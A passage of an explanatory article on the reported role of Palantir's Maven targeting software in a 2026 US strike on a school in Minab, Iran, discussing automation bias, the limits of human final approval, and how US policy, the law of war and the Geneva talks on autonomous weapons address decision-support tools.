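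Officials told Bloomberg that other factors were also to blame: the order for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, the military had cut its civilian-protection staff, and some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding errors in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to Hindustan Times.

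These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The software may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it didn't perform. That would be an unusual kind of automation bias, since they would have trusted the lack of a warning rather than anything the tool reported.

It is still unclear what part AI played in choosing the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The New Indian Express says the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack it. Both may be correct, because Maven could have recommended the site without deciding to attack it, and a system that ranks everything in a database will recommend sites that are listed there by mistake. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October only that he believed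 a human had made the final decision, though he is probably right.

Nearly all of these details come from one set of Bloomberg reports based on unnamed officials, so their appearance in several newspapers adds little evidence. The Pentagon has not published the investigation, which began in March. CNN reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), from Crust News, a site openly hostile to the administration, relays a further Bloomberg report that the findings will not be published until after 3 November at the earliest.

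If the reported account is right, a final human approval was a poor safeguard, because the approver was probably looking at the same outdated entry as the software. An analyst had seen the playground years earlier, and that information needed to reach the database. Schools are easy to count, and nobody had to weigh competing considerations to know that this one should be off the list. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, this error belongs with the targeting errors, where the goal is clear and the data are poor.

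The administration made the value judgement earlier, when it chose an overwhelming first day over a slower one with more checking. Elected leaders have the authority to make that choice, but no published record shows whether anyone told them about the harm it might cause, and no one has yet publicly answered for the result. The statement that a human decided can be true without identifying that person or explaining what they knew.

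Some of Pfaff's measures would have been useful here. He asks whether a system's displays are up to date and whether its conclusions agree with what other parts of the organisation know. For a target file, these become simple questions, such as when somebody last looked at the site and whether any other database describes it differently. A staff can check these for every target without a theory of trust, and software is well suited to the task.

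### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (reissued in January 2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define a single appropriate level or require a person to approve each strike. Weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as certain systems for defending ships and bases.

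The stricter reviews apply to a missile that picks its own target, but largely not to a tool like Maven, a database and ranking system that may influence hundreds of strikes in a day. Such software can suggest coordinates for a Tomahawk, but people approve them, and the software itself isn't a weapon.

The law of war covers those strikes regardless of how the target was chosen. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. If there is doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes, they must presume it isn't. The United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, has disputed how far such presumptions bind everyone, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Its *Law of War Manual* says the rules on distinguishing civilians and on proportionality impose obligations on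 persons, not on weapons.

The law therefore deals most directly with who is accountable. No treaty explicitly requires a person to approve each strike, although many governments argue that nobody can carry out these duties without exercising judgement over individual attacks. What counts as feasible is also open to argument. A reviewer may have only 14 minutes on the first day of a war, but if the government chose that pace, a slower one may have been feasible too.

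Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. Drafts have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The drafts are not binding, and because the group works by consensus, a single government can block the text.

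Like the American directive, the Geneva talks concern weapons that select and engage targets. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly began a separate discussion of other military uses of AI. That discussion can cover decision tools, but it has not produced binding rules either. A government could accept everything in the Geneva drafts and still run a campaign in which software proposes a thousand targets a day and people approve them.
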